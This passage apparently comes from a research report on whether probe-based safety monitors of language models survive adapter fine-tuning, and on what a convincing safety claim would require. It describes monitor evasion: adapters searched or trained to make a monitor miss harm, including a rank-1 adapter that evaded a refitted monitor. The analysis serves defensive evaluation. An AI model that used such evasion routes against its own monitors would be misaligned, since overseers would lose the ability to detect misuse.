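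These tests report only AUROC after adapter tuning, so they leave the alarm threshold untested. Results from moving anchored probes between models suggest this omission could be serious. In one safety task, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. Moving to a different model is a larger change than adding an adapter, but the same gap between the two measures could appear after adapter tuning.

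### What a convincing safety claim would require

A developer who claims that adapters are safe for a monitor should state the permitted ranks, matrices, layers, learning rates, training lengths and kinds of data, then test adapters drawn at random from that family. If 60 independent adapters all passed, the true failure rate could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence. With six adapters, the number used for Duan's LoRA results, it could be as high as 39% even if all of them passed.

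Random tests provide little evidence about an attacker, who can search for the rare adapter on which the monitor fails. As described earlier, Shire and Kim altered models to miss one category of harm, and several passed both the AUROC check and the estimated-rate check. They also cite research in which a rank-1 adapter was trained to evade a monitor, and refitting the monitor on the adapter's ordinary activations did not prevent the evasion. Anyone making a claim about customers' adapters therefore has to state whether they assume the customers are honest.

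The developer also has to show that the operating point survives, with false positives and missed attacks in each category staying within limits set in advance. This takes more data than most studies use. If a probe detects 80% of harmful prompts, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably establish that detection has fallen by less than 5 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The same test should measure task accuracy, because an adapter that learned nothing would also leave the monitor working.

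The developer needs to test separately whether the monitor covers new behaviour, using cases from the adapted model. This matters most when the adapter sits above the probe or the monitor reads a second pass without the adapter, because the old prompts will then always get the old scores. In both setups, the developer probably also needs a second monitor that reads the adapted layers.

The tests also have to include models of the size and design that companies deploy. Du and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Nur'aini and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion. Bakker and Louizos moved an anchored probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, where it reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. But the task was to identify correct answers to multiple-choice questions, which is easier than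 detecting misuse, and the experiment did not involve an adapter.

A model's design may matter as well as its size. Bakker and Louizos also moved to GPT-OSS-20B a probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct. This model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The moved probe's AUROC was 0.524, close to guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787. They could not tell whether the model's design caused the failure. Many large models use this design, so a developer can't assume that a monitoring method tested on small conventional models will work on them.
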